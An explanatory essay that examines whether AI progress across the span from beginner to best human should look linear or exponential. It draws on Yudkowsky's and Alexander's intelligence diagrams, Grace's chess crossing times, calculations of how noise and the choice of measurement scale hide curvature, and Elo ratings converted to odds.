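# Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential across the human range

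## The dispute over where human ability sits on a scale that includes animals

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often picture ability as a line, with simple animals near one end, humans further along, and machines moving up it. How suddenly machines will seem to pass us depends partly on how much of that line humans take up. A machine could spend decades between the weakest and strongest human minds if they lie far apart, but if they lie close together, it could go from worse than almost everyone to better than everyone in very little time. Writers on AI have argued about this distance for some twenty years, and the answer also affects how to read a graph of AI progress that looks like a straight line.

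The *human range* on a task is the span of performance from a weak or beginner human to the best human. In chess it runs from someone who has just learned the moves to the world champion. The *crossing time* is how long AI takes to get from the bottom of that range to the top. A *linear trend* adds the same amount in each equal period, like savings that grow by $100 a month. An *exponential trend* multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, like a debt at compound interest. On an ordinary graph, a linear trend is a straight line and an exponential trend is a curve that keeps getting steeper. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people call it fast or gradual depending on how long it takes. A *cross-species scale*, whose existence is part of the dispute, is a single measure on which animals, humans and machines could all be placed.

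### Yudkowsky's diagrams

The best-known picture of the line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, begins with the everyday scale, a horizontal line running from the "village idiot" (his label for a person of very low intelligence) to Albert Einstein. He thought this parochial because we deal socially only with other humans, which makes the differences between them look large. In the diagram he preferred, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues right to levels of intelligence that no living thing has reached.

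He contrasted this with a diagram that he attributed to some academics, citing Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI. The diagram spaces the mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" (an enhanced person) and Einstein evenly along the line. Most of the later debate is about whether the bunched or the evenly spaced picture is right.

Yudkowsky bases his case for the bunched diagram on anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same design. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction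 about planet-sized minds, though he admitted that fiction is not evidence.

The two sides may be measuring different things. The diagram has no units, and Yudkowsky was measuring distance "in the space of brain designs". Someone who measures distance by what a mind can do, such as how much physics it can produce, could accept everything he wrote about the cerebellum and still put Einstein far from the village idiot. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes *performance* from *development effort*, the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level. The same gap can be wide on one measure and narrow on the other.

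*My Childhood Role Model* is mostly about whom to admire and has little on how quickly AI will progress. Yudkowsky draws the inference about AI in another piece, which Nick Bostrom cites in *Superintelligence* (2014) and Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes. There he argues that an AI might seem to make a sharp jump in intelligence only because people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the ends of the scale, when they are "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general". The AI could cross the human range quickly without speeding up, because that range is short. This claim is separate from the mathematician I. J. Good's more famous idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself and so accelerates.

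In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) later illustrated the inference with hypothetical dates. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030, a forecaster using the evenly spaced diagram would expect it to match the average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if the bunched diagram is right, he pointed out, AI could match the average person on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein on January 2nd.

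### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered this line of thought in two short posts in January 2015. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, she agreed that human brains are very similar, but argued that this tells us little about how hard it is to get from the worst of them to the best by engineering.

Grace compared human minds to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon of repairs, because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car requires. Someone building a first car from scratch who has almost matched the slowest car in the yard may still be two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation between people, weak human minds could be like the slow cars, faulty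 copies of a good design. Grace also took the anatomical argument to its extreme. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and AI passed the ability level of dead people long ago, but it did not then quickly pass the living.

I think this seriously weakens the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. It doesn't show that the crossing will be slow, though. To show that, Grace needed a record of what machines have done.

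Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level past Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. Go, poker, machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to her to be improving gradually. (Later summaries by AI Impacts give times ranging from around 50 years for chess to 3 years for one test of image classification.) She reasoned that if programs built for one task cross the human range slowly, general AI will probably take a while to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Adding together many skills that each improve gradually, at different times, shouldn't produce a sudden change in the total.

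Grace cautioned that this may not hold beyond board games, which are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. Progress in chess may have come mostly from faster hardware, while progress in general AI might come from better algorithms or more data. Human thinking may also scale better than chess programs do. Grace estimated that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware (a fixed gap in Elo ratings means fixed odds of winning). By what she called a very rough calculation, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. If that is even roughly right, an AI that worked as people do could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

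The recorded tasks surely also lean towards those on which humans and machines stayed comparable for long enough to make an interesting contest. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Alexander's essay, observed that nobody has a graph of digital computers gradually approaching the best humans at arithmetic, because they passed them too quickly for anyone to draw one. Grace had already listed arithmetic among the fast exceptions, as a particularly easy or narrow problem. The bias still weakens any claim about the typical task, though it doesn't change the fact that chess took four decades.

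### Alexander's attempt to reconcile them

Alexander had once found the narrow-range argument convincing and had used Go to illustrate it. Within about six months, programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. He changed his mind about the data after seeing Grace's longer view of Go. The winning program, AlphaGo, was a big leap, but Go programs had been improving fairly gradually for years before it, and measuring only from the professional level leaves out that earlier progress.

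The argument still seemed like common sense to him, but a set of records was evidence against it. His 2017 essay considers four theories that might reconcile the two.

- Mutational load, which he took from Grace: harmful mutations keep human ability widely spread, however hard it is to improve on the basic design.
- Purpose-built hardware: brains evolved for jobs like swinging through trees, so people play chess by a slow kind of emulation, and the worst of them may play about as badly as anyone can.
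- Widely varying sub-abilities: a machine is far above humans at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and the average happens to land inside the human range.
- A wide human range: humans are so far beyond every other animal that even the differences among them are large on the scale.

He was unhappy with the first three explanations. Mutations might explain why people differ, but he still felt that a mouse is immeasurably further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein. Driving counted against the hardware theory, because it uses exactly the abilities that brains evolved for, yet machines seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. He also saw no reason why the average of several sub-abilities should fall within the human range so often.

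The wide-range theory holds that the evenly spaced diagram was closer to the truth. Alexander illustrated it with an invented "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that starts at zero and gains a steady four points a year reaches the chimp after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half and Einstein after fifty. It spends three quarters of that time in the human range without slowing down. Alexander thought the theory explained the data very well and also found it rather shocking. He wasn't sure he believed it, partly because he couldn't decide whether to compare species by ratios or by differences.

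He drew two opposite lessons from it for AI. A wide range means that steady progress would take a long time to cross human level in things like common sense or political judgment, as it did in chess. But if evolution covered such a large distance from apes to people so quickly, then intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic recipe exists. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but then easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

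### The argument for a straight line

Alexander's theory explains slow and steady progress with a wide human range and a linear trend. People have also treated straight-line progress as evidence about the trend itself. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) cites computer chess as a case of sharply diminishing returns. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

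But a straight line is also what an observer might see if ability were growing exponentially and humans filled only a thin slice of the scale. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A cross-species scale exists, so that animals, humans and machines all have a place on one measure of ability.
2. The human range is narrow on that scale.
3. The ability of AI grows exponentially on that scale.
4. Therefore progress at human level will look linear, and a straight line there does not count against exponential growth.

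None of Yudkowsky, Grace or Alexander puts the argument in this form. Yudkowsky says the human range is narrow, but he uses this to predict an apparent jump and doesn't mention a straight line. The mathematical step, that a smooth curve looks straight if you zoom in far enough, is basic calculus. At least one commenter in an online discussion of human and machine intelligence combines that step with the narrow range, arguing that humans cover so little of the range of possible AI that returns would be roughly linear around human level but not further out. This passing remark contains most of the argument, but it leaves out the premise of exponential growth and the point about what a straight line is evidence for.

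This modest conclusion removes one piece of evidence for linear AI progress but adds none for exponential progress, because a truly linear trend would look the same.

The premises are much stronger, and one of them is that minds can be placed on a single scale. AI Impacts concedes that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds, and uses a rough intuitive spectrum instead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the spectrum. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and argue that intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". By "linear" they mean that ability lies along one dimension, not that it grows in a straight line. If they are right, there may be no single curve to call exponential, although the argument could still apply to one task at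 a time.

The narrowness premise requires the best human to be only a little better than the weakest *in proportion*. Yudkowsky's diagram can make the human range look narrow simply because its scale extends far beyond Einstein. If Alexander's Zoological IQ were extended to a million, everything from mouse to Einstein would shrink to a dot at the left-hand end, just as in the diagram. But Einstein would still score four times as much as the village idiot, so an exponential trend would climb four times as fast at the top of the human range as at the bottom, and would look like a curve.

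Many people doubt that the human range is narrow in any sense. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post that disputes what it calls the "Yudkowsky-Bostrom intelligence chart", suggests that in mathematics, writing, programming and many other fields the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The post relies heavily on intuition, but it explains clearly why the width matters for takeoff. The wider the range, the longer the interval between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human existence.

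The claim that ability grows exponentially also needs evidence. Growth in computing power isn't enough, since in the chess example someone observed linear gains in ability while computing power grew exponentially. Grace's crossing times also limit how fast ability can have grown, and the narrower the human range, the lower that limit. Suppose the best chess player is only twice as good as a beginner on the right scale, whatever that is. If programs took forty years to cover that distance, their ability doubled once in forty years, which is growth of under 2% a year.

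## Why an exponential looks straight across a narrow range

The claim that an exponential trend looks straight across a narrow human range can be checked mathematically, without knowing how AI will develop. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave an early version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), writing that an exponential curve approximates a straight line when viewed only briefly. He used this to explain why even sophisticated forecasters assume that the current pace will continue.

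Kurzweil was writing about a short stretch of time, while the argument about the human range concerns a short stretch of ability. For an exponential the two are equivalent, because equal periods of time multiply ability by the same factor. The argument depends on how short the stretch must be for the curve to look straight, and how long a period of seemingly linear progress that can explain.

### The size of the bend

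Assume for now that ability has a scale with a true zero, so that it makes sense to call one player twice as good as another. Let C0 be the ability of a beginner and let the clock start when AI reaches that level. Under exponential growth, the ability of AI after time t is

C(t) = C0 · e^(gt)

where g is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The top of the human range is r times the bottom, where r is the *width ratio*. If the best human is twice as good as a beginner, r is 2.

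AI reaches the top of the range when e^(gt) equals r, so the crossing takes ln(r)/g. The slope of the curve is g times the current ability, so it rises from g · C0 at the bottom to g · r · C0 at the top, a factor of r, the width ratio. With r = 1.1, AI improves only 10% faster at the end of the crossing than at the start. It improves 100 times as fast at the end if r = 100, and the curve is then clearly not straight.

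If a beginner scores 1 and the best human scores 2, a straight line between those scores reaches 1.5 halfway through the crossing time, while an exponential reaches the square root of 2, or about 1.414. The exponential is then 0.086 below the line, which is 8.6% of the total rise.

The general formula takes a little more work. Let u be the share of the crossing time that has passed, from 0 to 1. The line has then covered a share u of the rise, and the exponential has covered (r^u − 1)/(r − 1). The gap between them is widest where the two have the same slope, which happens when r^u = (r − 1)/ln(r). Putting that back in gives

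largest gap = [ln((r − 1)/ln(r)) − 1]/ln(r) + 1/(r − 1)

When r is close to 1, the gap at each moment is approximately (ln(r)/2) · u(1 − u), which peaks at ln(r)/8 halfway through. The approximation remains good until the range gets quite wide.

| Width ratio r | Crossing time, in doublings of ability | Largest gap, as a share of the rise | Approximation ln(r)/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
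| 2 | 1 | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 16.9% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 45.9% | 57.6% |

The formula for the gap doesn't include the growth rate g. Between the same two levels of ability, an exponential that doubles every week has the same shape as one that doubles every century, and only the scale of the time axis differs. So we can't tell how fast ability is growing just from how straight a record is inside the human range.

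A line through the two ends also exaggerates the bend most observers would see, because they would fit a line to all the points. Lowering the line by half the largest gap halves the largest error, to about 4% of the rise at r = 2 and 13% at r = 10.

Kurzweil estimated that the pace of technical progress was doubling about every decade. At that rate, ability grows by a factor of only 1.07 in a year, and the curve departs from a straight line by less than 1% of the year's gain. This helps explain why people who judge by recent experience don't notice the bend.

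### How noise hides the bend

Real measurements don't fall exactly on a curve, because a system can get lucky or unlucky with the questions on a test, and some systems are better than others released at the same time. Suppose the scores scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of 5% of the total rise and are evenly spaced over the crossing time. How many scores would it take to detect the bend?

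1. For a fairly narrow range, the exponential is close to u + c(u² − u), where c = ln(r)/2. A straight line has c = 0, so detecting the bend means showing that c isn't zero.
2. If n evenly spaced scores have noise σ, the standard error of the estimate of c is about σ · √(180/n). (The 180 arises because a straight line can imitate most of u². The part that it can't imitate has a variance of only 1/180.)
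3. For c to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for detection, n must be 720σ²/c², or 2,880σ²/ln(r)².
4. With σ = 0.05, this is 7.2/ln(r)². At r = 1.1 it comes to 793 scores, and at r = 2 it comes to 15.

At r = 4 the formula gives about four scores, so a few decent measurements would be enough across a wide range. With so few scores, the exact number depends on where they fall. If the first and last are exactly at the two ends, 11 are enough at r = 2. Scores near the middle of the crossing are especially valuable, because the ends alone don't show whether the path between them is curved or straight. *Representative and Efficient Designs* (McClelland, 1999) illustrates this for curves in general.

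These numbers of scores give only about a 50% chance of detecting the bend, because the expected estimate lies exactly at the threshold and the actual estimate will fall below it about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many scores, or about 1,600 at r = 1.1 and 30 at r = 2.

The calculation also assumes that the noise shrinks with the range. If the noise stays at 5% of a beginner's score at every width, the answer at r = 2 is the same, but at r = 1.1 it rises to about 79,000. The formula also assumes that each score deviates from the trend independently. If a new method lifts every system above the trend for several years, the record will bend for reasons unrelated to the underlying law, and testing more systems in those years won't help much.

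Biologists face this problem with r close to 2. A cell roughly doubles in size between its birth and its division, and biologists have long disagreed about whether that growth is linear or exponential. Murdoch Mitchison concluded from measurements of single yeast cells that it was linear. Cooper (2006), in *Distinguishing between linear and exponential cell growth during the division cycle*, argued that it is exponential, because new cell material immediately helps to make more. He plotted both laws over one doubling, and when he added small errors to the exponential one, its points looked as if they lay on a straight line.

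Cooper also reanalysed measurements of the bacterium *E. coli* from which Kubitschek had concluded that growth was linear, not exponential. The exponential line Kubitschek tested depended on only two of the data points. When Cooper plotted the same measurements on a logarithmic scale, they were compatible with either linear or exponential growth. *The time-profile of cell growth in fission yeast* describes the same difficulty in telling the two apart, and attributes it to uncertain measurements and to how little the predictions differ over a single doubling. It still favours a third pattern for its yeast, two nearly straight stretches with faster growth in the second.

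Cooper's solution was to measure the slope directly. Researchers can give cells a radioactive ingredient for a short time and measure how much they absorb. The uptake stays constant through the cell's life if growth is linear and doubles if growth is exponential. In one such experiment, larger *E. coli* cells absorbed more than smaller ones. The method works because it measures new growth without subtracting one uncertain size from another. Subtracting successive AI scores would not avoid this problem, because each difference contains the errors of both scores.

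He had another argument, based on more than one doubling. A cell that grows linearly might add 0.1 units of mass in each interval until it divides. Its two daughters would then add 0.2 between them, so the total growth rate would have to jump at division, which doesn't happen with exponential growth. The difference between the two laws is hard to see within one cell's life but becomes obvious across generations.

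Linear growth can just as easily be mistaken for exponential growth. In *Distinguishing different modes of growth using single-cell data*, Kar, Tiruvadi-Krishnan and colleagues (2021) simulated 2,500 cell cycles of purely linear growth and ran a regression that other researchers had used as evidence of exponential growth. Exponential growth should give a slope of 1, and they calculated that linear growth would give 1.04. Plotting growth rate against cell age did distinguish the two. Applied to real *E. coli*, this method showed that the cells lengthened faster than exponentially late in the cycle. If length is a fair measure of size, this counts against Cooper's proposal that exponential growth is universal.

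Biologists took decades to get this far, even though they can watch thousands of cells cross the same range under controlled conditions. AI crosses the human range on a task only once, so if that range is as narrow as a doubling, a scatter of test scores is unlikely to settle whether AI progress is linear or exponential.

### Other curves also look straight

Any smooth curve looks nearly straight across a narrow enough range, so a straight stretch doesn't show that the underlying growth is exponential. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts out like an exponential, is nearly straight around its middle, and then levels off.

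In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the *time horizons* of 15 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had interpreted the same data as exponential growth. Models released since September 2024 fell on the nearly straight part of the sigmoid, and its growth began to slow in June 2025. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible and argued that data alone couldn't rule out either curve.

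They also thought a plateau might come soon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results that includes the newer GPT-5.2, put the doubling time at about 4.3 months assuming exponential growth, down from METR's first estimate of seven months. But a curve that levels off fitted the same results about as well, since curves that later diverge can pass close to the same points.

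### Why a narrow range cannot explain a long straight line

An exponential looks straight across a narrow range, but AI also crosses that range quickly. The crossing time is ln(r)/g, which approaches zero as r approaches 1. If ability doubles every year and r is 1.1, AI gets from beginner to champion in about 50 days. To collect the 800 scores needed to see the bend, researchers would have to test 16 new systems a day. More likely, one system would be below the human range and the next above it, and the graph would have no points inside the range. This is much closer to the sudden jump in Yudkowsky's account than to a straight line.

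We can also estimate the growth rate from how long a record looks straight. Because ln(r) equals the growth rate g times the crossing time T, the largest gap is approximately gT/8. If a record stays within 5% of a straight line through its ends for 30 years, gT can be at most about 0.4, and g at most about 1.3% a year. At that rate, ability takes about 52 years to double and rises by less than half over the 30 years.

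So a narrow range can't explain every straight line. Ability that doubles every few years can look straight over a few months, but a line that stays straight for three decades, like the chess record that Princeton CITP cites, fits only very slow exponential growth, unless the scale straightens the curve, as a logarithmic one would. Such slow growth is still mathematically exponential, but it isn't what people usually mean when they say AI is improving exponentially.

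The conclusion that a straight line at human level is no evidence against exponential growth therefore holds only for an exponential slow enough to have barely curved in the time observed. A straight line is strong evidence against a faster exponential, and the evidence gets stronger the longer the line stays straight.

### Alexander's scores under both laws

Alexander's "Zoological IQ", with the mouse at 10, the village idiot at 50 and Einstein at 200, gives numbers for comparing linear and exponential growth over the whole range from animals to Einstein. His AI started from zero, but an exponential can't, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A fair comparison therefore has to start at the mouse.

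Let A be the starting score, B the bottom of the human range and Z the top. The share of the journey's time that AI spends in the human range is

- (Z − B)/(Z − A) under linear growth
- ln(Z/B)/ln(Z/A) under exponential growth

With Alexander's scores, the linear share is 150/190, or 79%, and the exponential share is ln(4)/ln(20), or 46%. Neither share depends on the speed of progress, but choosing a speed makes the difference easier to see. Suppose AI takes five years to get from the mouse to the chimp.

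| Level reached | Years after the mouse, linear growth | Years after the mouse, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chimp (20) | 5 | 5 |
| Village idiot (50) | 20 | 11.6 |
| Average person (100) | 45 | 16.6 |
| Einstein (200) | 95 | 21.6 |

The two laws match up to the chimp, but their dates for Einstein differ by more than seventy years. Within the human range, exponential growth takes five years to get from the village idiot to the average person and another five to reach Einstein, because each step is a doubling. The same steps take 25 and 50 years under linear growth. Here r is 4, which is wide enough for a modest number of good measurements to show the difference.

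Alexander used linear progress to explain why machines spend so long at human level. With his scores, exponential progress would also keep machines there for nearly half the total time, so a wide human range would partly explain slow crossings whether progress is linear or exponential. But exponential progress across a range that wide would be visibly curved, so a straight record would count against it.

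If the human range is narrow, with the mouse still at 10 but the village idiot at 100 and Einstein at 102, the linear share falls to 2/92, or about 2%, and the exponential share to ln(1.02)/ln(10.2), or about 1%. Whether progress is linear or exponential, AI spends nearly all of the time below the village idiot, then passes everyone in a small fraction of the time it took to get there.

Suppose measurement starts only when AI reaches the village idiot, at 100 points, and AI passes Einstein, at 102, exactly a year later. Growth of two points a year and growth of 2% a year both fit this record. Their predictions never differ by more than 0.005 points during the year, so no realistic test could distinguish them.

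The linear and exponential laws differ little within a narrow human range, but greatly outside it. The linear law implies that AI was at the level of the mouse 45 years before it reached the village idiot, while the exponential law implies 116 years. After matching Einstein, AI would take 459 years to become ten times as able under the linear law and 116 under the exponential one. The two laws would also differ greatly within the human range if that range were wide.

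Forecasts of time horizons show this kind of disagreement, though between exponential growth and something faster. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends, which matched the past data about equally well. On average, the steady exponential reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028, and an accelerating trend reached it ten months earlier. For a horizon of 125 years, the gap between these two trends grew to more than two and a half years.

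## How the choice of scale decides whether a trend is linear or exponential

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that ability has a scale with a true zero, but few measures of AI have one. The same machines can improve linearly on one measure and exponentially on another. The width of the human range matters only if there is a scale on which growth has a definite shape, so this first premise needs checking.

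### What each type of scale can show

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. An *interval scale* also has equal steps, and a *ratio scale* adds a true zero. On the Celsius scale, which is an interval scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water.

| Type of scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | What it can show about a trend |
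|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Anything that keeps the order | Whether ability is rising |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Whether equal periods bring equal gains |
| Ratio | Kilograms | Multiplying by a positive constant | Whether equal periods multiply ability by the same factor |

An interval scale is enough to recognise a linear trend. It also helps to recognise an exponential one, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gains, so an observer can still check whether they grow by the same factor each year. But it can't give a width ratio, because the best human's score divided by a beginner's changes whenever the zero moves.

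Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line. Suppose the best machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years. The base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the notation used earlier, C(t) = C0 · e^(gt) becomes

ln C(t) = ln C0 + gt

which is a line with slope g. The machines and their order are the same as before, and only the labels on the axis have changed.

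If we know only the order of machines' abilities, we can't say whether progress is linear or exponential, because we can choose a scale that makes any rising trend linear. For example, we could score each machine by the year in which machines first reached its level, and progress would then be exactly one point a year. This scale is contrived, but it preserves the order as well as any other.

Unlike the shape of a trend, the time AI takes to cross the human range doesn't depend on the scale used to measure performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts that time at about 49 years for chess.

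In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander compared species by encephalization quotient, a rough stand-in for intelligence that relates brain size to body size. The quotient is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger by ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger by difference (5 against 2). Although the quotient has a true zero, it doesn't settle which step is larger in intelligence, because intelligence might rise with the quotient, its square or its logarithm.

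### Converting chess ratings into odds

Chess ratings are unusual in having an exact conversion to a ratio scale. In the *Elo rating* system, a player rated R_A should score, on average, the following number of points per game against a player rated R_B:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If we ignore draws, P is the chance of winning, and the odds of winning, P/(1 − P), are 10^((R_A − R_B)/400). A 100-point lead gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1.

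The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, gives each player a strength s instead of a rating, and the chance of winning is

P = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The two formulas are identical if s = 10^(R/400), so an Elo rating is a logarithm of strength. In *General capability* (2026), a forum post about the vertical axes of AI graphs, Gregory Lewis points out that strength is a ratio scale. A player with zero strength loses to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. Ratings have no such zero. The highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, is 3.6 times a beginner's 800, but adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would reduce that ratio to 2.2 without changing any predicted result.

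Suppose chess programs rise from 1300 to 2800 in forty years.

1. They gain 1,500 points, or 37.5 a year. This is close to the average of 37.6 a year between 1957 and 2019 that Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, calculated from historical records.
2. Since 1,500/400 is 3.75, their strength grows by a factor of 10^3.75, or about 5,600.
3. One doubling of strength takes 400 · log10(2), or about 120 points. At 37.5 points a year, that is one doubling every 3.2 years.

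Two other accounts of the record show similar trends. A graph in the roboticist Moravec's *Robot* (1998) shows computer chess ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Prost's *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes a "strikingly linear" climb from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011.

| Record | Years | Rise in Elo | Growth in winning odds | Doubling time |
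|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 1,500 | 5,600-fold | 3.2 years |
| Moravec | 41 | 1,900 | 56,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| Prost | about 46 | 1,700 | 18,000-fold | 3.3 years |

On the odds scale, this growth looks far from straight. Halfway through the forty years, strength is 75 times what it was at the start, but only 1.3% of the total rise has occurred. The human range is also very wide on this scale, with Carlsen at 2882 about 160,000 times as strong as a beginner at 800.

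The chess line is straight because an Elo rating is a logarithm, and an exponential is straight on a logarithmic axis across a range of any width. Its straightness therefore doesn't depend on humans filling a thin slice of the scale. Nor does it imply that growth was limited to about 1.3% a year, as a thirty-year straight line on a linear scale would. On a logarithmic scale, a long straight line is evidence for steady exponential growth in the underlying quantity, since other kinds of growth would look curved.

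Prost cites experiments by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who found that a chess program gained about 200 Elo points for each extra half-move it looked ahead. The number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth, so exponentially faster computers increased search depth at a steady rate, which plausibly explains why ratings also rose steadily.

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. They concluded that linear improvement in chess needs exponentially more computing power, and contrasted this with the power laws that economists usually assume. But a 242-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by about 4, so chess follows a power law on the odds scale, with strength growing roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. Returns still diminish, but much less sharply than the Elo graph suggests. *Two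 AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also describes game performance as a power law in computing power.

### How far to trust the odds

The 5,600-fold figure comes from a model that multiplies odds along a chain of opponents, in fifteen steps of 100 points each, from a player rated 1300 to one rated 2800. This works only if odds do multiply in that way. Nobody has checked the figure by having two such players play thousands of games and counting the upsets.

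Elo originally assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game in a normal distribution. For small rating gaps, this gives almost the same odds as the present formula, but for a gap of 1,500 points it puts the odds against the weaker player at roughly 18 million to one. Lewis notes that chess moved to the present formula because weaker players won more often than the normal distribution predicted. That is a good reason to prefer the present formula, but mostly for gaps small enough that upsets happen.

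Chess progress can also be measured in units other than winning odds. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research progress, converts the gains of the chess program Stockfish into software efficiency with the formula exp(ΔE/143), where ΔE is the gain in Elo points. If that formula held from 1300 to 2800, the forty-year rise would equal about a 36,000-fold speed-up. At Thompson and colleagues' rate of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, it would equal about a 1.6-million-fold increase in computing power. Progress is exponential in all of these units, but the width of the range differs between them by a factor of up to nearly 300, and the doubling times run from about two years to just over three.

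Lewis also doubts whether reliable victory means great superiority. In his example, an employer is choosing between Alice and Bob, and Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will almost always hire Alice, but one who can only detect a 50% difference will often hire Bob. Alice's odds of getting the job therefore depend on how well the employer can tell the candidates apart, as well as on how good she is. Chess engines beat people almost every time partly because they never make the clear mistakes that lose games, and it isn't obvious that this makes them thousands of times better at chess. I still think odds are the best unit available for a game whose point is to win, as long as nobody takes "5,600 times the odds" to mean "5,600 times the skill".

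### Why test scores follow an S-curve

Most measures of AI are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions that give a percentage score. The score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress must slow near the top. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly grow exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, starting at 12%.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
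| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain since the year before | | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The odds grew at the same rate throughout, but progress might seem to be accelerating if you look only at the first three years, or to have stalled if you look only at the last three. Between years two and four, it looks linear.

Even large exponential growth can look nearly straight in the middle of an S-curve. Suppose the weakest person scores 30% on a test and the best scores 70%. The best person's odds of success are then 5.4 times the weakest person's. If the odds grow exponentially between those two levels, a plot of them falls below a straight line by up to about 20% of the total rise. When the same growth is plotted as a percentage score, it differs from a straight line by no more than about 1% of the rise. This is a third way for an exponential to look straight, besides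 a narrow range and a logarithmic axis.

There is some theory behind the S-curves. Fogelson and colleagues, extending earlier work, start from a model's *loss*, roughly its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). With computing power K, the loss falls as a power law, L = A · K^(−α). The chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L), so if an answer needs T correct tokens in a row, and the errors are independent,

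accuracy = e^(−LT) = e^(−A · T · K^(−α))

This is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. Near the top, the error rate is approximately LT, and halving it takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. Real errors are surely not independent, but the formula still explains why computing power must grow exponentially for scores to rise steadily through the middle of the curve.

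The same results can also be plotted on a scale with no upper limit, by counting how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes nine errors in ten, so it counts as one full step on this scale. Measured this way, progress continues in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power.

Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who work with AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so the benefit stops growing once the code is 100% correct. The other wants the AI to complete ever longer tasks, which has no obvious limit. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any bounded measure, models trained on a fixed budget eventually catch up with models whose budgets grow exponentially. On an unbounded measure, the gap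 closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. A government that wants to know whether a few rich companies will keep their lead could get opposite answers from two reasonable measures of the same ability.

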